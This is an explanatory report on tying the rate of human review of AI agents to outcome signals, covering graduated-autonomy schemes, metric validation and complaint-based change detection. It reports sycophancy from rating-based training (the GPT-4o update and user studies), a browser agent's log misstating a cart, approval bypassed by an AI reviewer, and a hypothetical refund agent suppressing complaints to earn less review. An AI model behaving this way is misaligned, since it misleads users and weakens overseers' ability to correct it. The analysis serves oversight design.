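# Using outcome signals to set how much human review an AI agent gets

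## What it means to let outcomes set the rate of human review

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code, calling other software, sending messages or moving money. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use agents, defines them in roughly this way. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can act on its own mistake, for example by moving a customer's money, before a person sees it. Organisations that run agents therefore tend to have people check at least some of the work. About 73% of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its business customers appeared to involve a person in some way. That figure is an upper bound, because Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls and tended to overstate human involvement.

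*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses "human oversight" for any mechanism by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Review is one such mechanism. Reviewers can prevent harm if they check an action before it takes effect, but afterwards they can only find the harm and perhaps repair it.

A pilot in Utah uses both kinds. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs an AI system that renews existing prescriptions for certain chronic conditions. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) describes three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews each renewal soon after the system issues it. In the third, clinicians check a random sample. The system moves to the next phase only if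 it has proved safe in the current one. According to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, the first phase covers 250 patients and the second covers the next 1,000.

The *review rate* is the share of an agent's actions or cases that a person checks before they take effect. The Utah pilot's review rate would drop from 100% to zero at the start of its second phase. Doctors would still read every decision, but a wrong renewal would already be at the pharmacy by the time they read it.

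Each change in the review rate needs a justification, which could come from what happens to the people the agent serves. An *outcome signal* measures this through, for example, complaints, ratings, returns, or whether users come back. These signals are cheap to collect, and most businesses already do so. It is much less clear whether businesses can responsibly use them to decide how closely people watch an agent.

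### The loop, with an invented refund agent

Suppose an online shop has an agent that reads refund requests, looks up the orders, and pays or refuses. The shop and all its numbers are invented. The loop runs like this:

1. The agent decides 1,000 cases a day. In 1% of them it makes a *serious error*, meaning a mistake that harms the customer and that a careful reviewer would have stopped. That is 10 a day.
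2. People check 20% of the cases, picked at random, before the decision goes out. Those 200 cases contain 2 serious errors on average. The reviewers' *catch rate*, the share of serious errors in reviewed cases that they notice and stop, is 80%, so they stop 1.6.
3. Customers experience the rest.
4. Of the customers hit by an error, 30% complain, and the shop needs 30 days to confirm that a complaint is justified.
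5. A rule looks at the confirmed complaints and raises or lowers the 20%. The next day's cases then go through at the new rate.

If N is the number of cases, e the agent's error rate, r the review rate and c the catch rate, the serious errors that reach users each day come to

N × e × (1 − r × c) = 1,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.8) = 8.4,

and about 2.5 of them lead to complaints. The other 5.9 leave no trace in either the review records or the complaints.

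The rule in step 5 can change only r, but setting r well requires knowing e, which nobody observes directly. Reviewers find some errors immediately, and complaints reveal others a month later. Even reviewing every case would only reduce the serious errors that reach customers from 10 a day to 2, because reviewers miss a fifth of them.

### Two published schemes, and the signals they use

Several designs from 2026 loosen human control as an agent proves reliable. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) sets autonomy separately for each skill, so an agent might answer routine questions on its own while a person still approves every payment. A skill starts in an observe-only state, then moves to a sandbox where a supervisor reviews every draft. In the next stage, a person approves each output before it has any outside effect. In the final stage, the agent uses the skill autonomously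 and people step in only for exceptions.

The main evidence for promoting a skill out of the sandbox and beyond is the correction rate, which is the share of outputs in a window of consecutive outputs that needed human correction. The rate must be lower than it was three windows earlier and below a fixed ceiling. Where a validated automatic scorer exists, enough of the outputs must also clear its threshold. A person must then record explicit authorisation for the promotion. The system can demote a skill without anyone's permission, and does so when the correction rate passes a limit or the inputs look too different from familiar ones.

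Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can mean either a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped checking. They recommend *seeded cases*, which are test cases with a known right answer mixed into ordinary work. Another problem seems at least as serious. Once a skill is autonomous, people look only at exceptions, and an error that nobody looks at counts as a success in the correction rate. The main trigger for demotion is therefore weakest where the agent has the most freedom, so catching errors there depends heavily on the automatic checks. The paper's pilot does not settle how much this matters, because it did not test the promotion rule. It tested quality scoring and recovery after a change of topic, using 40 to 60 prompts per condition and a language model as the judge.

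The Amazon Web Services (AWS) post *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a more mechanical pattern. Each agent gets a score from 0 to 100 based on its latest 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, efficiency for 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each. The score places the agent in one of four tiers.

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
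|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list only |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Write as well; a person approves high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify; anomalies go to review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything; people audit only afterwards |

Every agent starts on probation, however well it did in testing. To move up a tier, it must keep its score five points above the next tier's floor for the whole evaluation window. It moves down as soon as its score reaches the floor of its current tier. The gap between the two thresholds keeps it from switching repeatedly between tiers. Safety also has a separate minimum, so a high efficiency score cannot make up for unsafe behavior. The scores are based on automatic evaluations of each action, seeded cases (which AWS calls honeypots) and the decisions of human operators. If operators reject 30% of what the agent proposes, its safety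 score cannot exceed 70.

In both schemes, the signals are mostly corrections, overrides and evaluator scores, which are judgments people or programs make while looking at the agent's work. None of them measures *user welfare*, meaning how well users fare by standards they would endorse on reflection. *Hedwig* (2026), a design for coding agents, relies on a similar signal. When a simulated user approved 95% of proposals, the agent checked in less often on low-risk plans, though not when security-sensitive files were involved.

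A practical reason for the preference is that corrections and scores arrive immediately. The refund agent handles 50 cases, one AWS window, in a twentieth of a day, so about 600 windows have passed by the time the shop confirms a complaint. Fifty cases are also very few for judging rare errors. If 1% of cases had a serious error, about 61% of windows would contain none.

### The nearest thing in real use

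Meta has gone further than these designs by letting some code changes go live without any human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called RADAR. Many of the changes come from an AI tool that works through "runbooks", preset prompts for one kind of task, such as removing dead code. A runbook qualifies if, over the previous 60 days, it caused no production incidents, had few changes reverted (undone later by engineers) or rejected by human reviewers, and completed enough changes for its record to be informative. Each change must also pass fixed checks, a machine-learned risk score and an AI reviewer. Meta can permanently block a runbook that has caused an incident.

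The outcomes of earlier changes help determine whether a person reviews the next one. Meta also raised the risk cutoff as results came in, from the 25% of changes with the lowest predicted risk to the lowest 50%. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 of them live. Engineers reverted the changes RADAR reviewed a third as often as other changes, and production incidents were a fiftieth as frequent.

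Those ratios don't isolate RADAR's effect, because RADAR picks out the changes it predicts to be safe, and safe changes would cause fewer incidents under any kind of review. Adams and colleagues say that the comparison is not causal and that nobody assigned changes to RADAR at random. They also give one overall rate for the whole set, rather than separate rates for before and after the gate widened, so readers cannot see what the widening did. The larger limitation here is that incidents and reverts record only trouble that engineers noticed in a system. A feature that ran exactly as written but misled its users might never appear among them.

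The Utah pilot could in principle have tied review to what happens to patients, but so far its evidence mainly concerns whether clinicians agree with the system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months in, reports no serious safety incidents, but its main analysis covers cases where the system and the supervising clinicians disagreed. The office has left most outcome measures to later phases, when doctors will check less beforehand. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew over the first five months, but the sample was small.

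No public account seems to exist of a deployment in which complaints, ratings or repeat use set the rate of human review. Some companies may well run such rules privately, since customer-service departments have the data and the motive. Without published examples, the arguments for and against have to rest on related evidence and arithmetic.

### What people do when nobody writes a rule

Some of that neighbouring evidence comes from individual users, who loosen their control of agents without any formal scheme. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default for approval of each action, and users can switch that off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Over the same course of experience people interrupted the agent more: in 5% of turns for users with around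 10 sessions, and in around 9% for experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from start to stop.)

Anthropic interprets the curves as experienced users replacing approval in advance with active monitoring. That is plausible, but there could be other explanations. Some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people changing a default they never liked, and experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Interruptions are also only some of the corrections users make. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a separate collection of real coding sessions, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. When corrections typed after the agent had finished were also counted, users interrupted or pushed back on about half of all prompts.

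Approval settings may also be becoming a less reliable guide to how much people review. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which examined five commercial agents in May and June of that year, found that Claude sometimes let an AI reviewer clear an action without notifying the user, even when the setting was "Needs approval". An AI check may be useful, but it does not count towards the review rate, which covers only review by people.

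Anthropic, which sells the agent in question, uses its figures to argue against rules that would make people approve every action. It expects such rules to add friction without necessarily adding safety, and thinks the test should be whether people can monitor effectively and step in when it matters. This argument is somewhat persuasive for programmers, who see the result within minutes, can often run the code to check it, and are usually the ones who suffer if it is wrong. With the refund agent, the shop sets the review rate but the customer bears the error, and the shop doesn't find out for a month that the complaint was justified. An outcome signal is an attempt to give the shop the kind of feedback that programmers already get.

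### The case for using outcomes

Human review takes a lot of time, and agents produce work faster than people can read it. Adams and colleagues report that at Meta, the number of code changes per developer rose 51% in a year and the size of each change roughly doubled, with AI agents accounting for more than 80% of the growth. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) concludes that if a human must read every line, agents can produce no more than humans can read. An organisation in that position will cut review somewhere, either by using evidence to choose where or by leaving whatever is stuck in the queue unreviewed.

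A fixed review rate is not obviously the cautious choice, because it stays the same while agents change with every new model and every edited prompt. Nothing about the refund agent makes 20% the right rate. At a 1% error rate, the shop does 125 reviews for every serious error it stops. If the error rate fell to 0.1%, the shop would do 1,250 reviews per error stopped, and those reviewers could be doing something more useful. If the error rate rose to 5%, each stopped error would take only 25 reviews, and the shop would be leaving most of the damage unchecked.

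The strongest argument against relying only on human review is that outcomes can expose harms that reviewers miss. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology company supervise an agent that operates a web browser. One participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. The person waiting for the food would have noticed the missing dish. On another task, working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer. A later version of the interface helped a new group of twelve find errors faster, but accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and people who missed an error were more confident than before that the agent was right. These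 are small studies, and reviewers who do the same job all day may be better at it, or worse, since attention to routine approvals tends to fade.

Outcomes also cover the cases that nobody reviewed. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) develops methods for auditing as rarely as possible while keeping the share of AI errors that escape audit below a chosen limit. A central difficulty in that setting is that a decision gets feedback only if somebody audits it. For the refund agent, that would leave 800 cases a day without feedback. Complaints come from those cases too, without taking any more of the reviewers' time, and they come from the people the review is meant to protect.

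### Four difficulties

First, the metric may not track welfare. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses a refund may not know she was entitled to it, and a customer it overpays will probably give a five-star rating. Microsoft (2026) describes satisfaction scores and similar measures of customer-service agents as trailing signals that do not show whether an agent is competent. In the refund example, 70% of the customers affected by an error never complain, and they may differ from those who do.

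Outcomes also arrive late. The shop takes a month to confirm the complaints about one day's decisions. In that time, the agent decides another 30,000 cases, and about 250 more serious errors reach customers. If the agent gets worse, the shop won't see it in the confirmed complaints until a month later.

Review also affects the signal. Suppose the shop has people check every case as a precaution. Serious errors that reach customers fall from 8.4 a day to 2, and complaints fall from 2.5 to 0.6, even though the agent is no better than before. A rule that treated the drop in complaints as an improvement in the agent would then cut review, and more errors would reach customers again.

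Finally, the agent may influence the metric. The refund agent writes the messages that customers read, so it could word a wrongful refusal so smoothly that fewer people contest it. It could also make the complaint form hard to find, or win goodwill by giving refunds to customers who aren't owed them. None of this has to be deliberate. If the shop trains or selects its agents on complaint counts, versions that happen to suppress complaints will do well. A signal is *gameable* when it can improve without an improvement in what it is meant to measure, and here a better signal would also mean less review for the agent.

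## Checking whether a user metric tracks what is good for users

A rule that uses complaints or ratings to set the amount of human review works only if those numbers track how well customers fare, which depends largely on what the metric records. Some metrics record use, such as time spent or return visits. Others record stated reactions (a thumbs up, a star rating), events (a complaint, a reopened case, a refund paid on appeal) or later verdicts on whether the agent's decision or advice proved right. Any of these metrics can improve even when customers are no better off.

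| What the metric records | Example for the refund agent | How it could improve without helping customers |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Customers who buy again within 90 days | The shop cuts its prices, or a rival closes |
| Stated reactions | Star rating after the chat | The agent flatters people, or refunds those with no claim |
| Events | Confirmed complaints, reopened cases | Customers don't realise they were wronged, or give up on a long form |
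| Later verdicts | An auditor's opinion a month later | The auditor sees only the agent's own summary of the case |

Heavier use of an agent can be a good or a bad sign for users. A customer who contacts the refund agent three times in a week may like it, or may still be waiting for her money. Later judgments of whether the agent helped the user come closest to measuring welfare, but they are slow and take a lot of skilled people's time, so organisations usually rely on quicker, easier measures.

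### Why people may use more of what they value less

Much of the theory about usage metrics comes from work on social media. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips without really meaning to. The host, who wants to please, refills the bowl, taking what the guest did as evidence of what the guest wanted. Online platforms make the same inference when they treat long sessions as a sign of happy users. The paper's model shows how this inference can mislead even a platform that cares only about its users' welfare.

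In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and only the reflective side's preferences count as what the user really wants. The user goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. Four numbers describe what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective side while it is still interested.
- W is what the user could gain by spending the same time elsewhere.
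- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side wants to continue.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side, which then moves to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The reflective side wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Then it wants to stop, but the user cannot leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive side. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each wastes time worth W. So:

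expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away altogether.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and the platform makes its content steadily more moreish.

| p | Items per session | User's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 0 |

The platform's figures improve at every step until, beyond the last row, the user quits and session length drops from ten items to none. Suppose the platform had instead left p at zero and raised q to 0.9 by making content that held the reflective side's interest for longer. Sessions would again last ten items, but the utility would be 10, so session length alone cannot distinguish the two platforms.

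Content that hooks people is often more enjoyable too, so Kleinberg and colleagues also let p and v rise together. If v = 2 + p in the example above, utility at first grows with session length, from 5 to about 6.5 when p reaches 0.55. As p rises further, sessions lengthen from about 6 items to more than 14, while utility falls to zero. An organisation that tested its metric early on would correctly find that it tracked welfare, but that result would stop holding as the organisation kept optimising. This seems the model's most important lesson for review rates, because it is tempting to validate a metric once and then build a rule on it.

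The model describes streams that people consume for their own sake, so it fits a chatbot that someone talks to every evening much better than it fits the refund agent, which people use to get a refund.

### Competition for the metric

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the platform chooses the content. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) also models the people who make it. At least two creators compete to have their work recommended, and each decides how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks such as clickbait headlines. Both increase engagement, but tricks do so with less effort and make the user worse off. The platform recommends the piece with the highest engagement, excluding any that the user would rather leave than see.

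In the simplest version of the model, a piece with quality a and tricks b has engagement a + b. It gives the user a utility of a − b/t + α, where t is the user's tolerance for tricks and α is the value of content made with no effort. If tricks cost nothing, creators keep adding them until the user is barely willing to stay, and utility falls to zero. If the platform recommended content at random, creators would have no reason to add either quality or tricks, so users would get content worth α.

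Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking leaves users strictly worse off than random recommendations when all users have the same tolerance, tricks take less effort than quality, and α is positive. If α is zero or negative, users gain nothing under either system. With two types of user, either system can be better for users, depending on how far apart the two types' tolerances are. So an engagement metric can do worse than chance under fairly simple conditions, but the result doesn't show how often this happens.

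The paper also finds that when users are identical and tricks cost something, pieces with more tricks have at least as much quality, because creators need quality to keep users from leaving. Checking only whether high-engagement content is well made would therefore give a positive result, even if users gained nothing from it overall. Something similar could happen if a company keeps the agent versions that score best with users. A version might be more ingratiating as well as more competent, and checking only its competence would not reveal this problem.

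### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared engagement with people's stated preferences. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis and recruited 806 Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

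Tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). They also made readers feel worse about those opponents (0.17). Participants liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better overall (0.06), but liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones (0.18). Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. A metric of time spent would therefore have counted the algorithm as a success even for political tweets, where users preferred the chronological ones.

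Ranking by what people say they value might give them more of what they already agree with. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that each person said they valued most. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side, and hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The researchers note that with only twenty tweets to choose from, there may have been few civil ones from the other side.

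The audit covers one algorithm at one time, before Twitter became X, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. It also provides little evidence about lasting effects. Milli and colleagues cite a field experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which Guess and colleagues measured political polarisation two weeks to three months after the experiment began and found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on it. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) surveyed young American adults and had them design news feeds for imagined people. It concluded that ranking by stated preference could usefully complement engagement ranking. This is still evidence about which feeds people approve of, and in the Twitter audit, ranking by approval favoured political content that users agreed with.

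### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The closest documented case of a user signal taking precedence over human judgement is an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning inclined to please and agree with users regardless of merit. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

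OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

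Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations and an A/B test that gave the new version to a small number of users. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy was not an explicit item in the hands-on testing, and OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation that measured it. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' impressions because the signals from users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

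The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, over the next two days. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to limit the damage, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

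One weakness in this process is that OpenAI used thumbs data both as a reward in training and as a measure in its A/B tests, which also look at side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If the training taught the model to win approval by agreeing with people, the model was likely to do well on a test that measured approval. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but the testers were judging the behaviour directly.

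OpenAI was deciding on a launch and had no rule linking ratings to a review rate, but a rule that cut review whenever ratings rose would make the same choice automatically. As its main remedy, OpenAI committed to blocking launches on the basis of qualitative signals or imperfect measurements, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and give spot checks more weight. The case does not show that user feedback is worthless, since such feedback was among the signals OpenAI was watching when it recognised the problem.

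### High ratings for flattering answers

Later experiments have measured how flattering assistants affect the people who rate them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common flattery is. Across 11 models, the AI affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. When an online community had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

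They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In the first, people read a hypothetical conflict and an AI response that either took the user's side or agreed with the community's verdict. In the second, people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a live chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic responses made participants feel 62% more in the right in the first experiment and 25% more in the second. Willingness to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising, fell by 28% and 10%. Yet in both experiments participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a version in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and reached the same conclusion about repair.

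Participants stated these intentions immediately afterwards, and some in the live study may have been right not to apologise. But ratings rose as people became more certain that they were right, even though the conflicts were chosen to resemble ones where outsiders had faulted the user. A company that looked only at quality ratings and return visits would have preferred the sycophantic model on both measures.

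People also choose sycophantic systems when they have alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was the choice of 54.6%. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

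Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, come closest to testing ratings against an independent result. They made four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. Three had system prompts telling the model to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and the fourth had no special prompt. When a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers to factual questions, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the one with no special prompt 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. They then randomly assigned people to one version each. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with their version, and in another, 198 people used its feedback to revise emails.

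Participants rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. But the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions, as graded by another language model that was not told which version had been used. If a company based the amount of human review on user satisfaction, it would review the objective version most, although that version was the hardest to talk into an error.

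Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the unprompted one, so the ratings did not simply measure flattery either. The participants' ratings can also be reasonably defended, because respectful treatment has value and an assistant that people find unpleasant may serve them worse for that reason alone. Satisfaction scores capture this part of welfare, but they seem to be a poor guide to accuracy, which is what a reviewer would check.

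Users' ratings change when they learn the consequences of their choices. *RLHS* (2025) tested two shopping assistants based on a small open model. One was trained on feedback that people gave immediately, and the other on feedback that took later consequences into account. Participants decided whether to buy something and rated their satisfaction, then rated it again after learning how the choice had turned out. The assistant trained on immediate feedback scored marginally higher at first, at 3.74. After participants learned the outcome, its score fell significantly, and the other assistant scored significantly higher than it did, at 3.71. This suggests that many products could easily improve their ratings data by asking users for a rating after they find out what happened. For the refund agent, that would mean asking once the money has arrived or the appeal is over.

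### How much time developers thought they saved

Users can misjudge a tool even when it doesn't flatter them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a trial for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. For almost every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

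That slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. In a later trial, reported in February (METR, 2026), tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new ones, but both intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many developers would not take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. By November 2026, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) had compared people using two different models on the same programming task. Those with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to achieve what the others did in eight with Claude Opus 4.6.

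The first trial matters for user metrics because what the participants believed differed from what was measured. They were experts working on their own projects, and they knew roughly how long each task had taken. But they never saw the same task done the other way, so they had to guess at the difference. People who rate an assistant usually have to guess too, because they don't see what a different version, or a person, would have given them.

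Self-reports can be inaccurate even when they are consistent. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and found a median self-reported speed-up of threefold, and a self-reported rise of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. The answers were mostly consistent, but METR notes that it had little means of testing whether they were accurate. It looked closely at seven people who reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two measures. It could examine public work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain in value.

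### Where user metrics do track welfare

User signals can still be useful. Even in its account of the failed update, OpenAI writes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, longer sessions do mean happier users if nothing keeps them there on impulse and better content holds their interest for longer. The Twitter audit found that, across all tweets, engagement and stated preference pointed in the same direction, though only barely.

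The evidence suggests that users' reports are most reliable when they can see a specific failure and know what should have happened. Examples are a diner whose delivery is missing a side dish, and a customer who returned a coat, has the postal receipt and never got her refund. Users are much less reliable at judging how good advice was, or how much better off they are than they would have been otherwise.

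For the refund agent, this makes confirmed complaints a better choice than star ratings. Someone at the shop has checked each complaint against the order, so each one reflects a real error. But most customers hit by an error never complain, so the absence of a complaint is much weaker evidence that a case went well than a confirmed complaint is that it went badly. Until the shop knows which customers stay silent, a drop in complaints per case is therefore a poor reason to stop reviewing cases, though a rise is a fairly good reason to review them more closely.

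### Testing a metric before relying on it

To check whether the metric tracks what is good for customers, the shop has to compare it with careful judgements of individual cases. Of the roughly 252 serious errors that reach customers in a month, about 76 lead to complaints that the shop eventually confirms. The other 176 are among the nearly 30,000 cases with no confirmed complaint. A random sample of 2,000 from the whole month would contain only about five confirmed complaints. It is more efficient to review all 76 and draw the 2,000 at random from the rest.

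The judgements should be better than those of routine review, which also misses errors. The judge needs the original order and payment records as well as the agent's summary, and should not know how the customer rated the case. The standard is fairly clear for refunds, because the customer was either entitled to the money or not, but advice is harder to judge. Cheng and colleagues used the verdicts of an online community, and acknowledge that their human comparisons probably reflect American norms. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes another method, for matters of taste. The researchers surveyed people about their values, ranked each person's feed accordingly, and showed it beside the engagement-ranked feed, with neither labelled. Where possible, the shop should also ask some of the affected customers for their judgement, after telling them what they were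 entitled to.

The shop should next work out what share of the errors led to a complaint, and what share of the complaints pointed to an error. Overall agreement is misleading because, when errors are rare, almost any metric agrees with the truth almost all the time. If the shop treats every case with a confirmed complaint as bad and every other case as good, it will classify 99.4% of the month's cases correctly but miss 70% of the errors. For star ratings, it can compare how often serious errors occur among five-star cases and among the rest. If the rates are about the same, the stars contain no information about errors.

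The answers will be rough. The 2,000 cases without complaints should contain about 12 errors, but a count of 12 is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about half to nearly twice the observed rate. The shop could conclude only that between 19% and 45% of affected customers complain. Even this estimate requires 2,000 careful judgements, as many cases as the shop's reviewers now check in ten days.

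Averages can also hide poor results for the people the agent serves worst. In the Twitter audit, a small overall gain in stated preference concealed a loss on political tweets. Suppose that a tenth of the shop's customers write in a second language, that errors affect them as often as anyone else, and that only 3% of those affected complain. If 33% of the other affected customers complain, the overall rate is still 30%. If errors against the smaller group then tripled, about 50 more of its members would be affected each month, but the shop would receive only one or two extra complaints, too few to notice in the total. The shop therefore needs to draw extra cases from groups that may complain less, such as people with little English, older customers or those claiming small sums, and to report their results separately.

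A metric's validation also applies only to the version of the agent that the shop tested. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, but concluded afterwards that no launch is small. Naveed and Fain changed only the system prompt, and accuracy under pressure fell from 81.9% to 8.7%. The shop should therefore repeat the test whenever it edits the prompt or changes the model. Suppose a new version of the refund agent makes serious errors in 2% of cases instead of 1%, but explains its refusals so pleasantly that only 15% of the affected customers complain. About 16.8 errors a day would then reach customers, up from 8.4, but the shop would still confirm about 2.5 complaints for each day's cases.

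## Detecting that an agent has got worse

On an ordinary day, the refund agent's decisions lead to about 2.5 confirmed complaints. If its serious errors doubled from 1% of cases to 2%, there would be about 5. The shop wants to notice such a change quickly, but the count varies by chance from day to day. We assume for now that the shop can confirm each complaint on the day of the decision, although in reality this takes 30 days. We also assume that the daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for the number of rare, independent events in a fixed period.

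### Daily looks and long averages

Even when the agent hasn't changed, 4.2% of days bring six or more complaints. A manager who tested each day's figure at the common 5% significance level would therefore raise a false alarm about every 24 days, and would have a 72% chance of at least one in any given month. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) gives general bounds for repeated tests. If each test has a chance α of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in the first m tests is at most mα, and the average wait for the first is at least 1/(2α) + 1/2 tests. When α is 5%, that minimum average wait is only 10.5 tests.

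A stricter standard for raising an alarm helps less when checks are frequent. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) describes a factory where a standard control chart has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm per sample. The factory takes 30 samples an hour, so the chart would raise a false alarm about every 12 hours of production.

Averaging over a longer period smooths out the noise, but it also hides recent changes. If complaints doubled a week ago, the 30-day average has risen only from 2.5 to 3.1, and the 90-day average to 2.7.

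Any detection rule has to balance two quantities. The *false-alarm interval*, which statisticians call the average run length to false alarm, is the average time before the rule raises an alarm when nothing has changed. The *detection delay* is the average time from a real change to the alarm. The table shows both for the simplest kind of rule, which raises an alarm on any day when complaints reach a cutoff.

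| Cutoff (complaints in a day) | False-alarm interval | Detection delay if complaints double |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 days | 2.6 days |
| 7 | 70 days | 4.2 days |
| 8 | 235 days | 7.5 days |
| 9 | 877 days | 15 days |

Rules like these are called Shewhart charts, after Walter Shewhart, who introduced them for factories a century ago. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, point out that their main weakness is that they use only the current measurement. Four days in a row with six complaints each would be strong evidence of a change, but a chart with a cutoff of 9 would not flag any of them.

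### How CUSUM adds up the evidence

In 1954 E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total instead. His method is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + ln[P(x_t after the change) / P(x_t before the change)]), with W_0 = 0.

Here x_t is the number of complaints on day t, and W_t is the evidence so far that the agent has got worse. The logarithm is the *log-likelihood ratio*, which compares the probability of the day's count after the agent gets worse with its probability before. It is positive if the count is more probable after the change and negative if it is less probable. The rule raises an alarm when W_t reaches a threshold h.

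The max(0, ...) stops the total from falling below zero. Without it, the total would fall far below zero during a good year, and if the agent then got worse, the total would have to climb all the way back up before the alarm could go off.

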